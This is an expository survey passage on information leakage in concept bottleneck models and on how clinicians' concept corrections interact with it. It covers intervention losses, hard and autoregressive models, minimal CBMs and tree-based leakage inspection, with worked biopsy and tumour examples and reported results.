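In a 2026 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. His premises are that real concept sets are usually incomplete and that people don't want to give up much accuracy, even for a more interpretable model. He cites user studies to support the second. If both are true, an accurate model has to leak, because its head needs information about the label that the true concepts cannot supply. He argues that this leakage need not spoil corrections if the extra information is stored where a correction does not overwrite it.

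The second premise is disputable in medicine. In the biopsy example, a hospital could order a scan and add metastasis as a named concept, which would restore the lost accuracy without leakage. The scan costs money and takes time, and this solution works only if somebody knows which concept is missing. His argument is stronger for tasks such as predicting drug response from a slide, where nobody may know.

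Leakage is benign, in his definition, if it meets two conditions. He assumes that the values representing concept i can be split into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. R stands for all the remainders together. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The right side is what the input adds to the true concepts, as in the test for completeness, and sufficiency requires the remainders to hold all of it. The second condition, localisation, is

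I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". For localisation, the part that a correction changes must contribute about as much information about the label as the true concept does.

The single grade score in the biopsy example cannot meet these conditions, because a correction replaces the whole number and leaves no remainder. The developers could add an unnamed value that is 1 when the image contains the trace of metastasis and 0 otherwise, and have the head recommend therapy when the grade score plus this value exceeds 0.5. The patient with metastases then still gets therapy if the pathologist sets the grade score to 0. If the trace reveals every metastasis, sufficiency holds because the unnamed value supplies the half bit of information missing from the grade.

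For the same model, the two sides of the localisation condition differ by 0.19 bits even if the grade score is perfect, although no design could separate grade from metastasis more cleanly. True grade alone carries 0.31 bits of information about therapy, but it carries 0.5 bits once metastasis status is known, because grade fully determines therapy for patients without metastases. The difference arises because the formula takes the remainder into account on one side only. Since "≈" has no stated tolerance, a developer could not use localisation as a strict test.

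### Training with corrected concepts

Estimating these amounts of information is hard in a large network, so Espinosa Zarlenga proposes an extra training loss:

Lint = average of Ly(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output with all the predicted concepts replaced by their true values c. The loss measures how badly the head predicts the label from this corrected output. Independent training also trains the head on true concepts, but here the head receives the remainders too.

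In the biopsy example, the single-score model can't reduce this loss below 0.5 bits, because after correction its head receives only the true grade, 0 or 1, which leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about therapy. The model with the unnamed value can bring the loss close to zero. Training on Lint therefore favors models that store extra information where corrections don't erase it.

His proof that this loss favours sufficiency follows the same reasoning. With the best possible head, the average loss after correction equals the remaining uncertainty about the label:

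H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y; R | C). Because the remainders come from the input, I(Y; R | C) cannot exceed I(Y; X | C), and sufficiency holds when the two are equal. The proof assumes that corrections change only the concept part and that the head is flexible enough to use everything it receives.

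The proof does not cover localisation, for which Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions before complicated ones. If training keeps overwriting one unit with the true value of a concept, the head can most easily learn about the concept from that unit. The encoder would have to learn more to store a second copy elsewhere.

He tested this conjecture on a black box trained without a concept loss. During training, he overwrote 22 of its internal units with the true values of 22 bird attributes when calculating Lint. The units came to predict their attributes with an average AUC of 0.81, and correcting them raised the model's accuracy. This supports the conjecture for that network, though an AUC of 0.81 is well below the 0.94 of a model trained directly on the concepts.

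### Corrections that work despite leakage

The main experiments used the reduced bird task, with 22 of the 112 attributes. Corrections had little effect on several leaky models or made them less accurate. These models included a hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed values and a CEM trained without random corrections. After Espinosa Zarlenga added the Lint loss with a large weight, corrections improved both models. The added loss lengthened the CEM's training by only about 10%.

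His strongest case is the hybrid model, which was about 26 points more accurate than an independent CBM before any corrections, even though the two had nearly the same average concept AUC (0.937 and 0.939). After several corrections, the hybrid model was more accurate than the independent model was with every concept corrected, so it was still using information from outside the 22 attributes.

To check whether the two models used the named concepts the same way, he compared the five largest weights in their linear heads for each bird species. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45, while a hybrid model trained without Lint shared 2.01 with the independent one. He concludes that anyone who calls the independent model interpretable has little reason not to call the hybrid interpretable too.

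The comparison leaves out the combined effect of the small weights. Five concepts, each with a value of 1 and a weight of 2, add 10 to a species' score. If the 500 unnamed values also average 1, a weight of 0.05 on each adds 25. The hybrid's large lead in accuracy suggests that its unnamed values strongly affect its predictions. A user who checked the five most important concepts could confirm that the model uses them sensibly and still not know what decided the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage explains no more and makes more mistakes.

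Concept completeness also affected whether models responded to corrections. With all 112 attributes, the models that had not responded before now did, though some only slightly. He repeated the tests on four other tasks, which used a larger set of bird attributes, everyday objects, animals and scenes. On the animal task, with nine of the 85 attributes, a joint CBM trained with Lint was more accurate than the independent model at first but lost accuracy as he corrected its concepts. Correcting its concepts overwrites leaked information, as the pathologist's correction does in the biopsy example.

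Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that benign leakage does not by itself make a model respond properly to corrections. A hybrid model may separate its named and unnamed values perfectly but have a head that ignores the named ones. He also accepts that leakage may disrupt corrections when new inputs differ from the training data, as they can when a model is used at a different hospital. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem.

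*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) provides evidence for restricting leakage by comparing a CEM with LDCBM, a model designed to give the head fewer ways to bypass the named concepts. On bird photographs, correct values improved LDCBM's predictions more than the CEM's, and almost as much as a standard CBM's. LDCBM also lost more when every value was wrong. Restricting leakage therefore gives a doctor more influence over the prediction. Whether that is desirable depends on how often the doctor is right about the concept.

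### A correction that makes the error larger

Verghese and colleagues answered the position paper in October 2026. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the authors, and so is Banerji, who helped to develop the CTL and ICL scores, so the two sides of the dispute overlap. For any set S of corrected concepts, they define intervention harm as

η(S) = (average loss after correcting S) − (average loss without corrections)

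Unnamed values stay fixed during the correction. A positive η means the true values made the predictions worse on average. Full harm is η after correcting every named concept, and partial harm is η after correcting only some of them.

Their theorem states that harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The proof uses an artificial case with one named concept C and one hidden factor U. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are independent. The outcome is a number, Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The encoder predicts C wrongly with probability p, and the model stores one unnamed value:

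Z = Ĉ ⊕ U

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which is 0 when two values are the same and 1 when they differ. Z records whether the second finding, U, is the same as the first. The head can work out U by comparing Z with the predicted concept, Ĉ, and its prediction is Ĉ + b(Ĉ ⊕ Z). If someone later changes the first finding but not Z, the head gets the wrong value for U.

Suppose b = 2 and p = 0.1. In a case where C and U are both 1, the true outcome is 3.

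| Situation | Concept value | Z | U worked out by the head | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder is right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Encoder is wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Same case after correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The other three combinations of C and U give the same squared errors. Since the encoder is wrong in 10% of cases, the average squared error is 0.1 before correction and 0.4 afterwards, a harm of 0.3. In general, the harm is (b² − 1)p. The correction fixes the named concept but makes the head infer the wrong value for the hidden factor, which has twice the weight.

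Localisation holds exactly here because both sides of the condition equal 1 bit, but sufficiency fails. Once C is known, the input can add 1 bit about the outcome, and Z falls short of this by the entropy of the encoder's errors. At p = 0.1 the shortfall is 0.47 bits, nearly half of what sufficiency requires. At p = 0.001 it is only 0.01 bits, but the encoder's errors are then so rare that b must be about 17 to produce the same harm of 0.3. The theorem's unlimited harm comes from making p small and b very large.

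A larger b also stretches the range of the outcome, and squared error grows with that range. A variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance of 1/4, so the variance of Y is (1 + b²)/4. Dividing the harm by this variance gives

4p · (b² − 1)/(b² + 1)

The fraction is always below 1, so the harm relative to the outcome's variance stays below 4p. With p = 0.1 and b = 2, the relative harm is 0.3/1.25, or 24%. Raising b to 100 increases the harm to about 1,000, but the relative harm only to just under 40%. With p = 0.001, the relative harm stays below 0.4% for any b. In this construction, the harm therefore becomes negligible relative to the outcome's spread as sufficiency comes closer to holding. With p = 0.1, 10% of predictions are wrong both before and after the correction, but the errors are larger afterward.

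The theorem still shows that the two conditions do not guarantee helpful corrections, since supplying a true value in the example increases the average error. Espinosa Zarlenga had not claimed such a guarantee for every head, as his remark about hybrid models shows. The example is also not evidence against training with Lint. After correction, the error would be zero if the model stored U itself as its unnamed value, whereas even the best head would have an average squared error of 0.36 if the model stored the exclusive-or. Training with Lint would therefore lead the model to store U directly, provided that it finds this solution.

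### Correcting one concept at a time

A doctor with limited time will correct a few concepts and leave the rest, but Lint tests the model only after every concept has its true value. Correcting only some concepts can worsen the prediction even without leakage, if the errors in two concepts cancel out and the doctor corrects only one.

*TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for which this could happen. The model compares two MRI scans of a patient with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and predicts whether the tumour has responded to treatment. The encoder estimates the tumour's size on each scan, and fixed formulas calculate the percentage change. Growth of at least 40% in volume sets a flag for progressive disease.

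Suppose a tumour has grown from 10 to 12 cubic centimetres, or by 20%, which counts as stable. The model overestimates both volumes by a fifth, at 12 and 14.4, so its estimate of growth is still 20%. If a radiologist corrects only the first volume, to 10, the model calculates growth of 44% and sets the flag for progression. If she corrects both volumes, the flag stays off. The incorrect flag makes a wrong final prediction more likely but does not guarantee it, because the trained head that makes the prediction also receives other concepts.

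Verghese and colleagues propose a second loss to prevent harm at these intermediate stages. It compares the model's loss before and after the correction of one more concept:

Lmono = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

The average covers training cases and randomly chosen stages, from the first correction to the last. If a correction raises a patient's loss from 0.01 to 0.69, the penalty is 0.68, and if it lowers the loss, the penalty is zero. The formula applies this cut-off to each case separately, so a large improvement for one patient cannot cancel a deterioration for another.

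The full training loss is then

L = Ly + λc · Lc + λint · Lint + λmono · Lmono

Verghese and colleagues block the penalty Lmono from changing the concept predictions directly, because the model could otherwise lower the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately. Lmono can change only the unnamed values and the head.

A head that ignores the named concepts would also have an Lmono of zero, because corrections would never change its predictions. A doctor's corrections can therefore do little harm without being useful. The other losses discourage such a head when the true concepts add information that the unnamed values lack, but with a wide side channel, the unnamed values may already carry most of that information.

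### Results along the way to full correction

The first test used simulated data with five named concepts and between two and 15 hidden ones. Five named concepts were few enough for Verghese and colleagues to check all 32 combinations of corrected and uncorrected concepts and all 120 orders of correction. When the model was trained without Lint or Lmono, 84% of the orders included at least one combination that did harm. Training with Lint made the fully corrected predictions better than the uncorrected ones, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding Lmono reduced the largest harm from a partial correction by up to 99.7%. At moderate weights, the two losses changed accuracy by no more than 0.043 percentage points.

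Giving the hidden concepts, those missing from the concept set, more influence on the label increased full harm and the share of harmful orders. It had no detectable effect on the size of the largest partial harm (p = 0.47).

The second test used bird photographs. The researchers chose 80 sets of 50 attributes from a list of 312, so that some sets left much more uncertainty about the species than others. For each set, they trained three hybrid models with 32 unnamed values, one without the extra losses, one with Lint and one with both. Fifty concepts have too many possible orders to check them all, so they tested every model on the same 512 random orders.

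| Training | Orders with a harmful state | Largest partial harm, average over sets | Accuracy without corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Lint | 91.2% | 0.0054 | 78.21% |
| With Lint and Lmono | 51.4% | 0.0004 | 78.11% |

Without Lint or the monotonicity loss, accuracy was 77.94%, and correcting all 50 attributes increased the average loss by 0.0198. With Lint, correcting them all decreased the average loss by 0.0019, but more than nine in ten correction orders included at least one intermediate state that was worse than no correction. The monotonicity loss reduced that share to about half.

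These percentages make the problem look larger than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any of its 49 intermediate states. Even the worst state found among the sampled orders raised the average loss only slightly. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the right species. An increase of 0.0054 is equivalent to lowering p from 50% to 49.7% for every photograph, and an increase of 0.0004 is equivalent to lowering it from 50% to 49.98%.

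The average can be small even when a few cases are seriously harmed. The same 0.0054 would result if 99% of photographs were unaffected and the probability for the other 1% fell from 50% to 29%. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), editing the concepts raised accuracy on bird photographs from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits corrected 60.7% of the wrong predictions but made 9.9% of the right ones wrong. As shares of all photographs, 14.3% were corrected and 7.6% became wrong, or roughly one new error for every two removed. A hospital would need both figures, because the edits would help some patients and harm others.

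The extra losses also made the predicted concepts less accurate. Lint raised their average squared error from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding Lmono lowered it only to 0.146. Verghese and colleagues point out that they corrected concepts in random order, whereas a real user would probably start with those that look wrong or matter most. The share of harmful orders in practice could therefore be higher or lower.

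### Corrections in cancer models

Neither Espinosa Zarlenga nor Verghese and colleagues tested their methods on cancer data. Studies of cancer models have tested simpler corrections, with results that depend heavily on how the software enters the doctor's finding.

Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, trained a model on ultrasound images from 994 women, a quarter of whom had breast cancer. The model predicts five features that radiologists use to describe a lump, including its shape and whether it has a clear margin, and uses them to estimate whether the lump is malignant. The researchers corrected only features with a score on the wrong side of 0.5. In one version they set the probability of the right answer to 0.51, just past the threshold, and in the other they set it to 0.99.

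| Task head | AUC without correction | Corrected to 0.51 | Corrected to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Nonlinear | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Nonlinear, with one unnamed value | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

The small correction helped both heads that had only named features, and the large one reduced the AUC of all three heads. In either case, a radiologist would report the same finding, such as "the margin is unclear", and the software would set the corrected value. The confidence intervals overlap, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

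Bunnell and colleagues suggest that the heads had learned from the encoder's soft scores and could not handle values near 0 or 1. This could happen without leakage. Doubtful labels may also have contributed. The "true" features came from one radiologist, and a second agreed with her only fairly well on one of them, the appearance of the tissue behind the lump. A disputed finding has little weight when scored 0.51 but counts as certain when scored 0.99.

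The third row shows the problem with judging a model by harm alone, because the small correction neither worsened nor improved the prediction. Bunnell and colleagues think this head relied on the unnamed value and ignored the named features.

In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, correcting concepts improved the predictions on all three tasks. The model had concept labels for 10% of its training patients, and the test replaced every concept prediction on the wrong side of the threshold with the true value. The AUC rose from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses, from 0.767 to 0.801 for calcifications and from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules. Corrections had the most room to help with nodules because the model had predicted their concepts least accurately, with an average AUC of 0.642.

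The large gain for nodules probably overstates what a doctor could achieve. For those scans, both the concepts and the benign or malignant labels came from radiologists' ratings. A correction therefore gives the model the radiologists' description of the nodule, which helps it predict their judgment, an easier task than predicting what a biopsy would find. The test also assumes that somebody knows which concepts are wrong, but in practice a radiologist would have to check all seven.

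Tarek and colleagues train their brain tumour model to handle corrections by replacing each estimated tumour size with its true value, with a probability that rises from 30% to 80% during training. They also penalise any difference between the predictions with and without these replacements. In their tests on 361 pairs of scans from 91 patients, this training contributed more to performance than any other component, and correcting concepts could improve the predictions.

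Their penalty discourages any change that a correction makes to the prediction, whereas Lmono penalises a change only if it makes the prediction worse. For example, if the model has measured a growing tumour as stable, correcting the size ought to change the prediction, but their penalty discourages that change too. The two penalties have not been compared on the same cancer data, so it is unclear how much this difference matters to a radiologist using the model.

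### When the doctor is unsure or wrong

All these tests use values that the researchers treat as true, but a doctor sometimes cannot judge a concept, for instance because the relevant tissue is missing from the slide. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) examines the common practice of entering 0 in such cases. If a bird's wings are out of sight, the software records "black wings" as absent, even if the species has black wings. The study applied this practice to photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. The corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A cancer model would need a "cannot tell" option that keeps the model's own score for that concept.

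Mistakes in the training labels limit how much later corrections can improve accuracy. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting every concept raised accuracy to 99.8% for a model trained on clean labels. A model trained with 40% label noise was less accurate, even with every concept corrected, than the clean model without any corrections. The study also simulated expert error by entering wrong concept values. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few of these mistakes, so a pathologist's occasional slip may matter less than consistent errors in the training labels.

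## Methods that reduce leakage

The intervention losses leave leaked information in a model but train it so that corrections still help. Other methods keep the information out of the concept scores or stop the task head from using it. Most of them lower accuracy when the concept set is incomplete, because the head loses evidence that the named concepts do not provide.

### Yes-or-no concepts and independent training

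The simplest remedy combines hard concepts, which are rounded scores, with independent training, in which the head learns only from true concept values. Rounding hides the exact score, and independent training prevents the head from learning what the encoder's usual values or mistakes mean. In the biopsy example, scores of 0.05 and 0.20 both become "low grade", so the head no longer receives the information about metastasis that the exact scores carried, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

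*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) shows how much accuracy is lost on three tasks. The first task is recognising handwritten digits from measurements such as length and thickness, and the second is recognising birds from 45 attributes. The third is predicting from intensive-care records whether a patient will recover or die, using 18 concepts that describe how severely six organ systems are failing. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. All the concept models use a small neural network as the head.

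| Model | Digits | Birds | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded concepts, independent training | 46.3 | 56.1 | 82.7 |
| Soft concepts, independent training | 45.1 | 53.7 | 82.6 |
| Soft concepts, sequential training | 52.3 | 65.2 | 83.3 |
| Soft concepts, joint training at λ = 0.1 | 98.2 | 72.3 | 83.7 |
| Black box | 100.0 | 84.4 | 92.7 |

On the digits, the joint model was 52 points more accurate than the rounded one. It predicted the concepts less accurately (83.4% compared with 89.9%), so better concept predictions cannot explain its lead, and most of the lead must come from leakage. On the intensive-care records, removing the leakage lowered accuracy by only about one point. All the concept models were at least nine points less accurate than the black box on these records, so leakage does not always make up for missing concepts.

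Two studies that seem to conflict on whether rounding stops leakage completely used different training and measurement methods. Parisini and colleagues measured no leakage in their hard CBMs, while Almudévar and colleagues found that hard models were not consistently better than standard CBMs at removing unwanted information. Parisini and colleagues trained the head on true concept values, whereas Almudévar and colleagues trained it on the model's own rounded predictions. Almudévar and colleagues also measured the information in the encoder's internal values before rounding, so their figures include information that the head never receives.

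A head trained on rounded predictions can still use a weaker leak, because the encoder's mistakes may carry extra information. Suppose every tumour with many dividing cells is also high grade. An encoder could label some low-grade tumours with metastases as "low grade, many dividing cells", a combination that never occurs in the true labels. A head trained on the encoder's output can learn to predict therapy from this combination. A head trained on the true labels has no examples of it, so it can get these cases right only by chance. An accurate encoder makes few such mistakes, which limits how much information they can carry.

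Mahinpei and colleagues warn that the obvious remedies for leakage do not fully work. Their meaningless digit concepts helped prediction even as yes-or-no values. But the true values of those concepts contain the information that helped, so this part of their result is not leakage in the sense used here.

Rounding also discards the encoder's real uncertainty about a concept. Lockhart and colleagues try to keep it with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off to see how much the answer varies. They report that this gives soft scores without leaked information. But the answer would probably vary more for a tumour close to the boundary between low and high grade, and closeness to the boundary leaked in their earlier test with soft scores, so developers should still calculate the CTL of these scores.

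### Modelling relations between concepts

Hard models also lose accuracy if they predict each concept separately. Suppose a tumour shows either solid growth or well-formed glands, but not both, and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. If the software draws a yes or no for each concept independently, a quarter of the draws contain both findings and another quarter contain neither.

Havasi and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses the earlier answers to predict the later ones:

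p(c₁, …, cₖ | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

Once this encoder has drawn "solid growth", it can give "well-formed glands" a probability near zero. The model draws 200 sets of yes-or-no concepts for each case, applies a head trained on true concept values to each set and averages the predictions. If a doctor corrects a concept, the model sets that concept to the corrected value in every draw and gives more weight to the draws in which the encoder gave that value a higher probability. Setting "well-formed glands" to yes therefore also lowers the probability of "solid growth", even though the encoder draws "solid growth" first.

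They tested the method on the bird photographs and on records from 17,289 hospital patients. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which alerts staff that a patient may be deteriorating. Its 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", fully determine the score. In the table, a case counts towards concept accuracy only if the model gets every concept right.

| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: score right | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: species right |
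|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The soft model with λ = 0.01 almost never got all of a bird's attributes right, yet it identified the species correctly in 82% of cases. The autoregressive model was about as accurate without relying on soft concept scores, and correcting its concepts improved its predictions.

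The bird results probably overstate the method's benefit, because each species has one fixed list of attributes, so a few correct attributes almost determine the rest. The hard models also had a more flexible head than the soft ones and trained for at least two and a half times as many passes through the data. On the hospital records, where the concepts do not come from a fixed list for each label, the gain over the ordinary hard model was about two points on both measures. Training on these records took about an hour instead of nine minutes.

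Averaging over draws restores some of the leakage that rounding removes. In the biopsy example, a head trained on true grades gives a 50% probability of therapy for "low grade" and 100% for "high grade". A low-grade patient without metastases has a score of 0.05, so 5% of the draws are "high grade" and the average probability is 52.5%. A low-grade patient with metastases has a score of 0.20, which raises the average to 60%. Averaging therefore still ranks the patient with metastases higher, whereas rounding would give both patients 50%.

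Stochastic CBMs, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues proposed in 2024, model the relations between concepts without a fixed order. The encoder outputs a joint normal distribution over the log-odds of all concepts, including how strongly each pair varies together. For example, the estimated log-odds might be −1 for "high grade" and 0 for "many dividing cells", each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation might be 0.8. If a pathologist then raises the first value by 2, from −1 to 1, the expected value of the second increases by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which moves its probability from 50% to about 83%. A pathologist's correction therefore also changes the predictions for related concepts, even when the correction is wrong.

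In tests by Almudévar and colleagues, corrections worked better in autoregressive and stochastic models than in standard CBMs. How much accuracy these models lost depended on the data. On everyday photographs, the stochastic model was 62.3% accurate and the autoregressive model 68.9%, compared with 73.8% for the standard CBM. On animal photographs, all three were within two percentage points of one another.

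### A side channel that can be switched off

Modelling relations between concepts does not supply a missing concept, so Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no values. The encoder learns these values while the head is trained on the true named concepts. The missing information can then pass through the side channel instead of the named scores. In the biopsy example, one of these values could record the trace of metastasis.

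A second, smaller network estimates which unnamed values usually go with a given set of named concepts. The model can use these estimates in place of the values it computed from the image, which switches the side channel off. For a patient with a low-grade tumor and metastases, the predicted probability of therapy would be near 100% with the channel on and 50% with it off. An oncologist who saw both numbers would know that the recommendation depends on something other than grade.

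The same two versions of the prediction give an estimate of how complete the concept set is:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

The numerator is the information about the label in the true concepts, and the denominator is the information about the label in the concepts and the image together. In the biopsy example, the ratio is 0.31/0.81 = 0.38 if the image reveals every metastasis, and 1 if it reveals none. In practice, the denominator comes from a trained model, so a side channel that fails to find the missing information makes the concepts look more complete than they are.

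Havasi and colleagues then trained models with only some of the concept groups. The hard models matched the accuracy of a leaky joint model when their side channel was on, and that of a hard model without a side channel when it was off. Corrections remained effective, but they helped less on the bird data when the model had only one or two attribute groups.

This differs from Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid models, in which corrections had little effect until he added the Lint loss. The more likely explanation is that Havasi's head learns from the true named concepts together with the unnamed values, which is the arrangement Lint rewards. The number of unnamed values is unlikely to explain the difference, since the bird model had 100 of them and eight yes-or-no values are enough to give each of 200 species its own code. The side channel is still as hard to interpret, and it may also hold information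 about the named concepts.

### A penalty on extra information

Almudévar and colleagues try to remove the extra information from the encoder's internal values. Their minimal CBM, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, aims to make I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) as small as possible. This is the information about the image that remains in the internal value zⱼ once the true concept is known. Under their assumptions, it comes down to adding one term to the usual loss:

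L = Ly + λ · Lc + γ · Σ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

For a yes-or-no concept, the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The weight γ (gamma) sets how strongly training pulls all cases with the same true value towards the same number. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each internal value, which blurs small differences.

An encoder might give low-grade tumours a value of −4 if there are no metastases and −2 if there are. If these were ordinary log-odds, the average concept loss would be 0.07, only slightly more than the 0.05 for a value of −3 in every case. The new term adds γ for each low-grade patient, so it discourages a pattern that the concept loss barely penalises.

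The noise determines how large γ must be. If the two groups lie a distance d on either side of −3, even the best head reduces the average task loss for low-grade patients by less than d²/2, while the new term rises by γd². Leaking therefore never lowers the total loss in this example when γ is at least 0.5. Developers cannot rely on that figure, because real images involve many concepts and training is imperfect.

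The researchers tested three values of γ. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of uncertainty about unlisted properties that the internal values remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal. The second is the percentage of final predictions that were correct.

| Model | Coloured solids | Everyday photographs | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
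| Minimal CBM, low γ | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

On the coloured solids, a high γ removed the measured leakage but also lowered accuracy by 70 points. The task was to recognise an object's shape, and the listed concepts contain little information about shape. The autoregressive and stochastic models also scored about 30%, which suggests that the true concepts do not allow higher accuracy.

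The low-γ result on the same pictures shows that the measure can miss leakage. That model removed most of the information about floor and wall colour, the unlisted properties in this test, but still recognised every shape. The true concepts support only about 30% accuracy, so the model's internal values must still have carried the shape itself. A developer who looked only at this measure would have concluded that little leakage remained. The CTL should reveal the leakage because it compares scores with the label directly.

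On the photographs, the penalty barely reduced the measured leakage and lowered accuracy by about three points. The relative reduction was larger on the birds, but the uncertainty ranges of the standard and high-γ models overlap. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely when images vary a lot. Tissue slides from many patients vary a great deal, and the method was not tested on medical data.

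The method does solve one practical problem with corrections. In a standard CBM that passes on log-odds, "yes" has no natural value because a probability of 1 corresponds to infinity, so developers usually enter the 95th percentile of the observed scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". A minimal CBM uses 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The value entered matters because in the breast ultrasound study by Bunnell and colleagues, entering 0.99 instead of 0.51 for the same finding turned a helpful correction into a harmful one. In the minimal models, corrections worked best at low and medium γ when they covered only some of the concepts.

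Developers cannot measure information about unlabelled properties, so they need another way to choose γ. Almudévar and colleagues found that the OIS ranked models in much the same order as their own measure, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90 on five datasets. This is more encouraging than the results on skin lesions, where Parisini and colleagues found no relation between the OIS and the harm from corrections.

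### Finding where the head uses leaked information

A leakage score for a whole model does not show which patients the leakage affects. Ragkousis and Parbhoo locate the leakage with decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. They first train a tree on the true concept values. Each leaf, or end point, holds patients whom the tree does not separate further. They then train a second, smaller tree within each leaf, replacing the true values of the concepts used to reach that leaf with the encoder's soft scores.

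The smaller tree must keep at least as many patients in each leaf as the first one. A new split therefore cannot result from a looser limit on group size and should reflect information in the soft scores. The size of the leak is the reduction in uncertainty about the label:

leakage = H(Y in the leaf) − average H(Y in the two new groups)

The average is weighted by group size. In the biopsy example, the first tree splits only on whether the tumour is high grade. All patients in the "high grade" leaf need therapy, so there is nothing left to split. Half of those in the "low grade" leaf need therapy, so the uncertainty there is 1 bit. A cut between 0.05 and 0.20 in the smaller tree separates these patients perfectly, so the leak is 1 bit for the low-grade group and zero for the high-grade group. An oncologist would learn that she can take the grade score at face value for high-grade tumours,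 but that for low-grade tumours the model uses something other than grade to decide the treatment.

In a test with the digits 6, 8 and 9, the first tree had 15 leaves. A sequentially trained encoder leaked usable information in three of them. In the worst-affected leaf, the leak was 0.23 bits, and the extra split raised accuracy from 44.9% to 57.7%. A jointly trained encoder leaked usable information in six leaves. In the same leaf, the leak was 0.97 bits, and accuracy reached 80.7%.

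Developers can keep the extra splits where they find them acceptable and delete them elsewhere, producing what Ragkousis and Parbhoo call a mixed CBM. On the bird data, the sequential version was 47.4% accurate, compared with 46.5% for the tree on hard concepts and 55.6% for a tree that could use soft scores everywhere. On the intensive-care records, the figures were 82.1%, 81.7% and 83.1%. Limiting leakage to some leaves therefore lost most of the accuracy gain that unrestricted leakage provided on the bird data.

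The method can miss leakage because it uses soft scores only for the concepts on the path to a leaf. If the score for "well-formed glands" contained the trace of metastasis but the first tree never used that concept, the smaller tree would receive only its true yes-or-no value, and the leakage would go undetected. Very small gains can also come from chance patterns in the training data, so developers should check each split on new patients. Ragkousis and Parbhoo add that the full tree becomes hard to read for large datasets, though a doctor could still examine the path for one group.

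### Removing a concept and retraining

Sometimes the inspection shows that a model relies on a concept it should ignore. A skin model might have learned that photographs with a ruler beside the lesion more often show melanoma. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) explains that deleting the ruler concept is not enough, because other concepts may still carry part of its information and the model may have made too little use of the useful concepts when the ruler was easier to use.

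Their method starts with an expert who looks through the model's concepts and marks the unwanted ones. The encoder then scores every training image for those concepts, which saves the expert from labelling each image. A separate classifier learns to tell the real pairs of ruler score and diagnosis from pairs in which the diagnoses have been shuffled. If η is the probability that a pair belongs to the shuffled set, the image gets the weight

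u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose a training set has 100 melanomas, 80 with a ruler, and 100 benign lesions, 20 with a ruler. Melanomas with a ruler make up 40% of the real pairs but would make up 25% after shuffling, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. Each melanoma without a ruler gets 0.25/0.10 = 2.5. The weighted totals for melanomas are then 50 with a ruler and 50 without, and the same holds for the benign lesions, so the ruler no longer helps predict the diagnosis.

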